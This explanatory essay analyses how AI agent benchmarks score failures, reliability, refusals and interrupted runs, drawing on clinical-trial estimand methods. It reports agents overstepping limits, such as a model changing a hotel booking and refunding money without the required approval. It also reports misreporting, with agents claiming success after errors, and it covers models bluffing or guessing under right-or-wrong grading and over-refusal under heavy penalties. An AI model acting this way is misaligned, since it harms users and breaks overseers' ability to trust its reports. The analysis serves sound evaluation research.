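Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models in ThinkingBox. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally. A company that looked only at the agent's reply and activity log would have mistaken most of these runs for successes.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a post on a Microsoft site, describes a traveler who wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 runs, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveler everything was done. A benchmark that ran this task once would have had a one in four chance of missing the problem.

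#### The price of a dependable task

Kundu and Milletari also report that the model with the lowest cost per successful run does not have the lowest cost per dependable task. The counts in the table show how this can happen. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same completion rate, so if their runs cost the same, their cost per success would be about the same.

Suppose a company only values tasks that an agent passes every time. It could divide the cost of running all 507 tasks once by the number the agent passes every time, which is 231 for GPT-6 Astra and 68 for Kimi-K3. By that measure, Kimi-K3 is cheaper only if its runs cost less than about 29% as much as GPT-6 Astra's.

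### Between random and fixed failures

Real agents mostly fall between the two versions of Agent A. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting messages and listings. Most models were tested in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions) and at three levels of reasoning effort. The December 2026 version covers 84,600 runs, with three runs of each combination. A November version covered 53,100 runs of 12 models.

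Overall, 42.9% of runs passed. Agents passed at least one of three runs in 59.9% of cases and all three in 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest completion rate, passed 62.5% of its runs, at least one of three in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%.

With the same 62.5% chance of passing every task, GPT-6 Astra would have passed all three runs of a task only 24% of the time. If it had failed the same tasks in every run, it would have passed all three 62.5% of the time. The actual figure was 48.8%, about two-thirds of the way from the first figure to the second.

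*EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about changes in land over four decades of satellite images, gives an even clearer example. Over three runs of 226 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193, never right on 20 and inconsistent on only 13. It averaged 89%, but a model with an 89% chance of answering each question correctly would have been right all three times on about 158.

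GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model on this benchmark, averaged 40% and was inconsistent on 100 questions. It was also much less consistent than Claude Opus 5.5, unlike many of the smaller models in the Princeton tests. Its outcome consistency by the Princeton formula was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for Claude Opus 5.5.

A pass^k figure also depends on how strict and consistent the grading is. On ShellBench's restaurant task, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs but passed only 220, mostly because they hadn't named all the files behind their choice. An AI model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and it agreed with human reviewers on about 90% of the criteria they checked. A typical task has seven or eight criteria and a run must meet them all, so an occasional grading error can make a consistent agent look erratic.

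#### Easy questions, asked 16 times

Even on very easy questions, models can score much lower when they have to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The models answered each question six times, and the researchers used the answers to estimate the chance that a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row.

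The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter family test, they averaged 86%.

Only part of that drop is due to inconsistency. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% on a single try to 92.4% on the family test, but it scored 97.5% when it only had to answer the same question correctly four times. Almost all of its drop came from having to get four different questions right. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from results that varied between runs.

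A family fails if even one of its 16 answers is bad, so small differences on a single try can become large ones on the family test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the family test. Opus 5.5 refused to answer in only 1.6% of its runs, but those refusals lowered its score by 4.4 points.

Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 63% to 81%, although it could already answer at least one question in every family at the low setting. So a model can become more reliable without becoming able to solve new kinds of problems.

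These results are for models rather than agents, and each question needed a single answer, without tools. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than for simple questions in general. But an agent may have to take dozens of steps like these in one run, and a mistake in any of them could ruin the result.

### How many runs are enough?

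Repeating runs makes a benchmark more expensive. Koc and colleagues estimate that each ShellBench run with GPT-6 Astra used $1.10 of computing, so its 4,500 runs cost about $5,000, not counting grading. Running each combination of task, harness and effort level once would have cost about $1,650.

Repeats can also make the completion rate less precise, because they take runs away from new tasks. Suppose a benchmark's designers can run Agent A 500 times. If its failures are random, the standard error of its completion rate is about 1.3 percentage points whether they run 500 tasks once or 100 tasks five times. If its failures are fixed, 500 tasks still give 1.3 points, but 100 tasks give 3 points, because the last four runs of each task repeat the first result.

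Two runs per task are often a good compromise. If A's failures are random, its two runs will disagree on about 18% of tasks (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), whereas they will never disagree if A always fails the same tasks. Outcome consistency can be estimated as 1 minus twice the disagreement rate, which is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 for random failures. This estimate also avoids the upward bias of the Princeton formula. Designers could spend the rest of their budget on more tasks.

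Two runs are too few to show that an agent will almost never fail at a particular job. Even 20 successes in a row are weak evidence of that, since an agent with an 86% chance of success would do this about one time in 20. GPT-6 Astra may therefore still sometimes fail some of the 231 tasks it passed in every run. To be 95% confident that an agent fails at a job less than 1% of the time, a company would need to see about 300 successes in a row.

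## Does a zero for failure encourage agents to gamble?

Suppose an agent has to make a slow program faster and can make either a safe change or a risky one. The safe change always cuts the running time by 20%. The risky one has an even chance of cutting it by 50% or breaking the program. If failed runs score zero, the safe change averages 0.20 and the risky one averages 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25, so the risky change has the higher average composite score.

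A penalty for failure can reverse this. If each failure costs c, the risky change averages 0.25 − 0.5c, which falls below 0.20 once c is more than 0.10. In general, the risky change is the better bet only if

chance of success > (safe saving + c) ÷ (risky saving + c)

| Penalty per failure | Average score of the risky change | Chance of success at which the two changes tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 40% |
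| 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 70% |
| 1.00 | −0.25 | 80% |

Gambling is sometimes the better choice. Someone with hundreds of slow programs, who notices at once when a change breaks one and can restore the old version, gains more by taking the risk every time. Scoring failure as zero encourages the wrong choice only when a failure sets the user back by more than 0.10 of the task's length, or six minutes on a 60-minute task. Many failures exceed that. On GDPval, for example, each failure with GPT-5 wasted about 0.28 of the time a professional needed for the task.

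Averaging only the successful runs would encourage the gamble even more, since the risky change would score 0.50 and the safe one 0.20. Ranking by completion rate would discourage the gamble, but it would also favor a safe change that saved almost nothing.

### Stopping scores no better than bluffing

Now suppose the agent has written a change that would save 50% but doubts that it works. It can hand the change over as finished, or stop and report that it couldn't do the job. If the change has a chance q of being correct, handing it over scores 0.5q on average and stopping scores 0, so handing it over scores higher even if q is only 1%. If the agent is certain that the change is broken, both choices score 0, so it still gains nothing by admitting failure. The user, however, may lose a day's work if the agent hands over a broken change, but only two minutes if it stops.

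Giving every failed run the same penalty doesn't solve this problem. With a penalty of 0.10, stopping scores −0.10 and handing over the change scores 0.6q − 0.10, which is higher for any q above zero. This penalty discourages the risky change in the first example but not the bluff in this one. To discourage bluffing, a benchmark has to penalize a wrong result more than an honest stop. If it deducts 0.10 only for wrong results, the agent should hand over the change only when q is above 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 17%.

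### The comparison with exams

These calculations show which option scores higher, but agents may not choose it. Most of the evidence on whether AI systems respond to such incentives comes from question answering.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess on exams. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. Developers who train and choose models by these scores will end up with models that guess.

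Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which gives a coding agent the same zero for a faulty patch (a proposed code change) as for admitting that it has no solution. The researchers doubt that adding a few tests for false statements will help while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. They would instead change the scoring of existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench.

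Under their proposal, each question comes with a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means losing 1 point per error, 75% means losing 3, and 90% means losing 9. A threshold of zero is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

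The instructions would state the threshold and the penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on how much harm an error does in each use, which the designers of a general benchmark can't know. If the rule is hidden, a model that guesses more will score best under a small penalty, and one that abstains more will score best under a large penalty. If the rule is stated, a model can adjust how often it guesses, and the same model may score best under both penalties.

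The proposal would need to change to suit a composite, because completed runs receive different scores. With a penalty of 3, an agent should submit a result that saves all of the task time only if it is more than 75% confident. The threshold rises to 86% for a result that saves half the time and 94% for one that saves a fifth. To keep the same threshold for every run, a designer would have to scale the penalty to the time saved.

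### Rankings that subtract points for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, already penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a partly correct answer or a refusal earns 0. The score is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Models are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

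The penalty changed which model came first. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly, 39% each. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but had the best score, 4.8, because it declined more often when it didn't know. Of the questions GPT-5 didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to 81% instead of declining, which works out to a score of about −10.

A model can still make up for guessing if it knows enough more than other models. Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, mainly because its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's. Those figures imply that it got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong.

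In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from October 2026, the penalty doesn't change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2, at three levels of reasoning effort, takes the top three places on both accuracy and the penalized score. At the highest level, it gets 79% of the questions right and scores 67, so it must get about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, but it isn't in the top three on either ranking.

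### Models that know the rule

These rankings show how a penalty changes scores, but not whether it changes what models do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They asked the questions first without mentioning scoring, then with the scoring rule added to each question.

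In one test, the added rule gave credit only for fully correct answers and told the model to make its best guess if unsure:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini went from declining most questions to answering nearly all of them. Only about one in ten of its extra answers was right, but that was enough to move it ahead of o4-mini on accuracy. This shows that a cautious model will guess when the rule rewards guessing. However, the instruction also told the models what to do, so the test doesn't show whether they would have worked out the best strategy from the points alone.

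Four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions under rules equivalent to losing 0, 1, 3 or 9 points per error. They declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, knowing the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

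Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1. Developers who compete on accuracy would therefore lose seven percentage points by releasing the more careful version.

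The SimpleQA experiment measures how well models adjust when they are told how answers will be scored, but people who use AI rarely say how confident they want it to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, therefore subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer without telling the systems. This measures how cautious they are by default.

### Agents trained on pass or fail

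An agent doesn't need to know the scoring rule to learn from it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts. One is a lucky guess that scores 1, while five wrong answers and two honest refusals all score 0. The average is 0.125, so training makes the lucky guess more likely and discourages the other seven attempts equally. The model learns nothing about the difference between a refusal and a wrong answer.

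*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a position paper, criticizes right-or-wrong rewards for giving no credit for declining. It uses this to explain an experiment in which training on school math problems was followed by more tool hallucination, such as calling tools that don't exist. The explanation is plausible. A direct test would be to train the same model again with some credit for declining and see whether tool hallucination decreases.

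Researchers already train with rewards much like the composite. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trains a model to adapt the software around a coding agent for each task. On coding tasks, the reward is

1 − s ÷ 80 if the agent fixes the problem within 40 steps, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the number of steps the agent takes. A fix on the last step earns 0.5 and one on the fourth earns 0.95. A four-step approach that works 53% of the time therefore earns slightly more on average than a 40-step approach that always works.

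*ExecCritic* (2026), which trains coding agents to revise their work after seeing test results, favors doubtful submissions more directly. It gives an agent 0 for submitting no patch and 0.1 for a patch that fails the training test, so an agent that expects its patch to fail still scores higher by submitting it. The paper uses this rule only for training and reports the final success rate separately.

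#### ThinkingBox before and after training

ThinkingBox provides the clearest evidence on how training with a zero for failure changes agents, and it doesn't show more gambling. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with a reward of 1 if the final records passed every check and 0 otherwise. The completion rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Kundu and Milletari report that after 50 training steps on tasks outside the benchmark, the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 runs rose from 38 to 107.

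The model also became more careful on the hotel task. Before training, it changed a booking without a manager's approval in 15 of 20 runs. After training, it didn't change the booking or the payments in any of the 20 runs.

This result is compatible with the arithmetic, because ThinkingBox doesn't treat every refusal as a failure. On some tasks, the agent can earn the reward only by refusing a request or waiting for approval, and an unauthorized change scores zero. The incentive to bluff remains on tasks that the agent should complete but can't, because an honest stop and a botched attempt both score zero.

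Li and colleagues used the same rule for failures throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty for wrong changes would have worked better. One hotel booking also doesn't show how the model behaves on every task that calls for restraint.

In their analysis of failed runs, mostly by models they hadn't trained, some agents carried on after a tool returned an error as if the action had worked, and some updated the wrong record while reporting success. This looks like bluffing, but an agent that misreads an error message would do the same without any incentive to gamble. So the evidence shows that models adjust their guessing when they know the rule, and that pass-or-fail training can make an agent more careful. It doesn't yet show that scoring failures as zero has made agents take more risks.

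### Testing before submitting

Agents can often find out whether a gamble has worked before they submit it. In the opening example, the agent could try the risky change, test it, and use the safe change if the program breaks. Its average would be 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35, with no failed runs. This is better than either change alone, so even with failures scored as zero, the agent has a good reason to test its work.

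The tests don't have to be perfect. If they miss one broken program in ten, the agent still averages 0.34 and fails in only 5% of runs. Testing would stop being worthwhile if it used up about 0.10 of the saving. That can happen when a benchmark measures the agent's own running time, but not when it measures only the speed of the finished program.

This reply is strong for tasks with good tests and a safe alternative, as in much of programming. It is weaker when the agent has no safe alternative. If its only solution fails a test that is sometimes wrong, submitting the solution still gives it a small chance of success that it would lose by stopping. Kalai and colleagues made a similar point in 2025 about models that can search the web. Search reduces errors, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

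Tests also miss some kinds of failure. In METR's study of 296 code changes, maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. An agent that relies on such tests may submit bad work without meaning to gamble, and a penalty won't change that unless the agent can recognize the problem some other way.

### Penalties that make agents decline too much

A penalty can also make an agent give up on tasks that it should attempt. If each wrong result subtracts 60 minutes from the score, Agent B from the earlier examples averages −2.4 minutes per task. If an honest stop scores 0 and B can't tell its good results from its bad ones, it should always stop. But if each wrong result really wastes only 15 minutes of users' time, they would lose an agent that saves them an average of 15.6 minutes per task.

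If B could detect every failure and stop, it would average 21.6 minutes however large the penalty was. The benefit of a penalty therefore depends on whether agents can detect their own failures. According to Princeton University's summary of its reliability tests, this ability has worsened in some cases.

Scores that penalize errors can make refusal look too good. On the original AA-Omniscience, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but note that no real model came close. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions when it had no scoring rule, but it wasn't too cautious by this standard either, since few of the extra guesses it made when it answered more often were right.

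Benchmarks can detect excessive caution by including both tasks an agent should do and tasks it should leave alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) counts an empty patch as correct if someone has already fixed the problem, and incorrect if the problem is new or only partly fixed. It reports separately how often agents leave the code unchanged and how often they fix the problem.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) multiplies an agent's result on a task it should do by its result on a paired task it should refuse, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that never refuses. To get credit for refusing, an agent must also tell the user that something is wrong. In 17.8% of runs on the tasks they should have refused, agents took no harmful action but gave no explanation, and *AgentAbstain* counts these runs as failures. Giving them full credit would raise the paired score of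 one model, Kimi K2.5, by 24 percentage points, although its users would still not know why nothing had happened.

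## Which stopped runs should count as failures?

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It completes 70 and saves 30 minutes on each, returns wrong results in 10, runs out of time in 10, and loses the last 10 to an outage at the company that hosts its model. If all 30 unsuccessful runs count as failures, the composite score is 21 minutes. If the researchers leave out the runs lost to the outage, it is 70 × 30 ÷ 90, or 23.3 minutes. If they also leave out the timeouts, it is 26.3 minutes. The score therefore depends partly on what the researchers count as a failure, even when the agent's work is the same.

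| How the run ended | Common treatment | Why it may be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong output | Failure | The task or its tests may be faulty |
| Timeout | Failure | Users may have no such deadline |
| Out of memory | Failure | Users may have more memory |
| Agent gives up | Usually a failure | The task may be impossible or forbidden |
| Safety system stops the run | No agreement | Another model may be able to finish the job |
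| Provider outage | Rerun or left out | The agent may have cut the connection itself |
| User cancels | Depends on the reason | The run may have been going badly |
| Grader changes its verdict | Latest verdict counts | The same work may pass on another try |

### Runs lost to outages

Outages can affect a large share of a benchmark's runs. In version 1.0 of Accelerate Bench, eight agents attempted each of 32 tasks three times, which produced 768 scored runs. Another 215 runs ended because requests to the model kept failing, and 108 because the computing infrastructure canceled them. Liu and colleagues gave these 323 runs no score and either continued them or started new ones. Counting them as zeros would have lowered the overall average score by 30%.

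A replacement run can give an agent a better chance of success than the original did. Each continued run in version 1.0 got a fresh eight-hour limit, and in one set of 91 continuations, 10 took more than eight hours in total. In version 1.1, Liu and colleagues replaced each interrupted run with a new one chosen in advance and kept its result whatever it was. Without such a rule, researchers could rerun only the disappointing results. If they reran every failure once, an agent with a 60% chance of success would succeed 84% of the time.

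A rule for interrupted runs must also cover those that succeed. Suppose a connection drops in 20 of 100 runs, and the agent recovers and completes the task in 10 of them. It also completes 48 of the other 80, or 60%. Dropping only the interrupted runs that failed raises the completion rate to 58 of 90, or 64%. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) avoids this by treating every run with a connection error in the robot's vision service as inconclusive, whatever the outcome. The researchers adopted that rule after an agent correctly reported that its vision was down but received a failing grade. In their first experiment, they had also counted 30 runs that ended in connection errors as failures.

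Such mistakes are easy to miss because the software often records a missing answer as a bad one. *MANGO Arena* (2026) has language models run companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 requests to a DeepSeek model failed, and so did 8 requests to GPT-6 Luna. The simulation treated each failure as an order for zero goods and logged a rule violation.

Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests a minute and disappeared once the researchers kept within it. Seven DeepSeek requests failed again in the next round because the model had spent its entire output allowance on hidden reasoning and never written an answer. The request limit was a problem with the setup, but using up the output allowance was arguably the model's own failure. *MANGO Arena* recommends reporting separately how often an agent made a decision and how often it never reached one.

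An agent can also cause what looks like an outage. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks and servers, reruns tasks that fail during setup. Once the agent has started work, the benchmark grades any damage the agent does, including disabling a network connection. If the damage prevents the grader from running, the attempt scores zero. Otherwise an agent could earn another try by breaking the system it was supposed to repair.

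### Time and memory limits

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that timeouts accounted for more than half of failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and for about 68% with some harnesses. Under the standard time limit, GPT-5.4's completion rate differed by 20 percentage points between harnesses, but the gap closed when the agents had more time. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, extra time cut the gap from 30 points to 5.

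The slower harnesses could therefore do most of the same tasks if given more time. Counting a timeout as a failure makes sense if the user needs the result within the time limit, as when an engineer is restoring a crashed website. For a job that someone leaves running overnight, a limit of an hour or two would penalize slowness that doesn't affect the user.

Accelerate Bench holds the agent responsible for timeouts but doesn't automatically score them as zero. The grader tests whatever program the agent has left and scores the run on the result. This works because the agent starts with a working program and improves it in stages, so an unfinished run may already have produced a faster version. A half-written report would be harder to grade this way.

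Running out of memory also counts as the agent's failure on Accelerate Bench. Whether that is fair depends on how strictly the computer enforces the limit. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model with the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed any run that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly, while the loosest had no cap.

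| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Effect on completion rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict limit | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the memory limit prevented many crashes but barely affected the completion rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models first installed a large set of data-analysis tools and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit.

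The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the completion rate by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the agents ran under matching conditions. Its engineers also noticed that completion rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but they didn't measure this.

A memory limit is easier to defend if a sound solution fits comfortably within it. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, they gave the known correct solution and the grader at least 1.5 times the resources they needed. Anthropic suggests guaranteeing each run a certain amount of memory and killing it only at a higher threshold. Both rules allow brief spikes in memory use but still fail an agent that uses far too much.

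### When the grader is wrong or changes its verdict

Even a wrong output may not be the agent's fault. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, although people and AI systems had reviewed the tasks before release. One task asked agents to speed up a database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. Other tasks broke after release because software packages or websites had changed.

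The repairs raised at least one agent's completion rate by more than 10 percentage points and moved some agents up to three places in the ranking, but the overall order stayed much the same. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used programming benchmark, are broken.

Sometimes the grader never runs. In a simulated conversation, grading may start only when the agent uses a particular command to end the exchange. An agent that ends it differently gets no grade, and according to *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), benchmarks usually store a missing grade as a failure. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) deliberately keeps such cases in its scores. Five Terminal-Bench tasks failed because their tests timed out, even with a one-hour limit. The same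 five failed for both systems the paper compares, so they lowered both scores without changing the gap.

A grader can also give different verdicts on identical work. Liu and colleagues took finished programs from Accelerate Bench and judged each one twice more. The two judgments differed on correctness for 3 of 96 programs by GPT-6 Astra and 7 of 77 by Hy4-Preview, a model from Tencent. In seven of these ten cases, the program's numerical output was close enough to the right answer in only one of the two judgments. The other three programs each failed to run in one of the two.

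One changed verdict can noticeably affect a score that gives failures zero. A correct program that halves running time adds 0.5 ÷ 32, or 1.6 percentage points, to an agent's score on the 32 tasks, and the agent loses all of that if the grader rejects the program. Regrading GPT-6 Astra's programs moved its score by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation), compared with 2.5 points between separate runs.

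In these cases, the error may be in the program rather than the grader. On many tasks the grader draws new test inputs each time, so a program that passes once and fails once may also give some users wrong answers. Grading each program several times and averaging the results would credit it for the share of inputs it handles correctly.

### Refusals and safety stops

Benchmarks differ in how they score agents that give up. *CoArena* (2026) counts giving up, running out of time and returning a wrong result as the same kind of failure. *AOS-Bench* (2026) left 36 runs unscored because they had stopped before grading. Technical faults stopped 34 of them, and Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in the other two. Two runs out of more than 1,300 hardly matter, but leaving all refusals unscored would reward agents for giving up on hard tasks, as a success-only average does.

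How to score a run is less clear when something other than the agent stops it. In version 1.1 of Accelerate Bench, Anthropic's safety system ended three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs because it flagged them as involving cybersecurity or biology. The tasks were ordinary scientific computing, such as searching for pulsars and simulating plasma. Liu and colleagues counted the three runs as zero, which gave Opus 5.5 an overall score of 59.4%. It scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks.

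Opus 5.5 might have produced a different result in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which normally passes a flagged request to an older Claude model that continues the work. Liu and colleagues' setup sent every request to Opus 5.5, so this fallback couldn't happen. They estimated its effect by substituting Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on the three tasks, which gave 65.2%.

Other testers do use the fallback. When a fallback model finishes a run, Artificial Analysis scores it like any other run. Vals AI, another testing company, has published two sets of results for Claude Opus 5, one that includes the fallback's work and one that counts the tasks it took over as failures.

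### Five ways to treat an interruption

Drug trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug, switch to another one or die. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as E9(R1), is a guideline from ICH, a council that sets common rules for drug trials. It calls these interruptions intercurrent events, describes five strategies for handling them and tells researchers to choose according to the question they want to answer.

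The treatment policy strategy uses the final outcome regardless of the interruption. If a patient adds a second drug, the later measurements still count. For an agent, this means counting the finished job even if a fallback model completed it, so the score measures what a customer gets from the whole service.

The composite strategy counts the interruption itself as a bad outcome. Ventilator-free days do this by scoring death as zero, and a benchmark does it by scoring a timeout as zero. The average score then measures how much an agent delivers per run, including the runs that end with nothing usable.

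With a hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what would have happened without the interruption. In medicine, they may have to guess how a patient would have done without a second drug. If an agent lost its connection, they can run the task again. The new result helps show what the agent can do when its provider is working.

The while-on-treatment strategy counts only what happened before the interruption. If a user cancels a run after 20 minutes, researchers score the code or notes the agent had produced by then. That score measures how useful the agent was up to that point, but not whether it would have finished.

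A principal stratum is a group defined by how its members would respond to treatment, such as patients who could tolerate a drug. Similarly, a benchmark could compare two agents only on tasks that neither agent's safety system would stop. That would show which agent is better at the work both can do.

Applied to the three stopped Opus 5.5 runs, the strategies give different scores:

| Strategy | Treatment of the three runs | Score on Accelerate Bench |
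| --- | --- | --- |
| Composite | Count them as zero | 59.4% |
| Treatment policy | Let a fallback model finish | 65.2%, with Sonnet 5.5 as the fallback |
| Principal stratum | Use only tasks that the safety system wouldn't stop | About 65.6% |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result without the safety system | Between 59.4% and 68.8% |
| While on treatment | Grade the programs as they stood when the runs ended | Unknown |

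The range in the fourth row covers everything from no time saved on the three tasks to all of it saved. The principal stratum figure is approximate because one run per task can't show whether the safety system would always stop the same three tasks.

### The objection to leaving runs out

Fleming, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies*, object to using three of the five strategies for a trial's main result: hypothetical, while on treatment and principal stratum. All three can lead researchers to discard data because of something that happened after treatment began. If the treatment caused that event, the remaining patients are no longer a fair comparison.

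They imagine a trial in which a quarter of the patients are frail, and the drug's only effect is to harm those patients, who soon stop taking it. An analysis of people still on the drug would then cover mostly healthier patients, while the control group would still include both kinds, so the drug could look harmless or even helpful.

Patients who stop treatment can differ greatly from those who continue. In one diabetes trial, patients had roughly 5 to 10 times the rate of major cardiovascular events in the month after stopping their assigned treatment as those who stayed on it. Fleming and colleagues would follow every patient to the end of the trial and include events such as death in the outcome.

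Cancer researchers face a similar problem. If they measure how long tumors respond to a drug only among patients who respond, they leave out everyone the drug didn't help. Fleming and colleagues prefer to give those patients a duration of zero, which closely resembles the zero-scored composite. If a drug doubles both the share of patients who respond and the average length of their responses, the average time in response across all patients rises fourfold.

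The objection applies to runs that users cancel. Suppose people start 100 runs and cancel 20, mostly because the agent is going wrong. Of the remaining 80, 64 succeed, which is a success rate of 80%. If only 4 of the canceled runs would have succeeded, the agent would have completed 68% of all 100 runs had none been canceled. Some users cancel for unrelated reasons, such as having to leave for a meeting.

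ICH makes a similar distinction between patients who stop a treatment and those who leave a trial. Researchers have to account for stopped treatment when they define the trial's question, while patients who leave the trial create missing data. ICH advises recording the reason, since a patient listed as "lost to follow-up" may have quit because the drug didn't work. A company that studies its own agent could likewise ask users why they canceled a run.

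Fleming and colleagues allow exceptions when the cause has nothing to do with the treatment. For example, trials could leave out data from Ukrainian hospitals after the Russian invasion of February 2022. Provider outages often seem to qualify, but they are more likely to interrupt longer runs. If outages occur at random, once every 50 hours on average, a one-hour run has a 2% chance of being interrupted and an eight-hour run has a 15% chance. Dropping interrupted runs would therefore remove a larger share of the long tasks, which may also be the hard ones. Liu and colleagues avoided this by ensuring that every agent had a scored result for every task.

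Keene, Wright and Fletcher (2025), in *Commentary on Fleming et al*, reply that when everyone is followed to the end, a patient who stops an ineffective drug and recovers on a different one counts as a success for the first drug. The fallback model causes the same problem. A score of 65.2% may be useful to a company that buys the whole service, but it credits Opus 5.5 with another model's work. Keene and colleagues think different questions need different strategies.

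The two sides disagree less about dropping participants entirely. Keene and colleagues agree that the main analysis of a major trial should include everyone, though not necessarily all their data. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* says that analyzing only the people who completed treatment as planned is a known source of bias.

Researchers often don't say which strategy they used. According to *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, 95% of the trials in one review reported at least one intercurrent event. The reviewers could work out how researchers had handled these events in only 125 trials (49%), and the researchers stated their strategy outright in just four of those.

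*SpecPath* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, sets a clearer example by sorting every run with a fixed sequence of checks. Timeouts, missing code and failed tests count against the agent. The benchmark excludes runs with provider or grader faults and reports how many it excluded.

Readers can use those counts to work out how much the exclusions could change a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested two models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it could solve.

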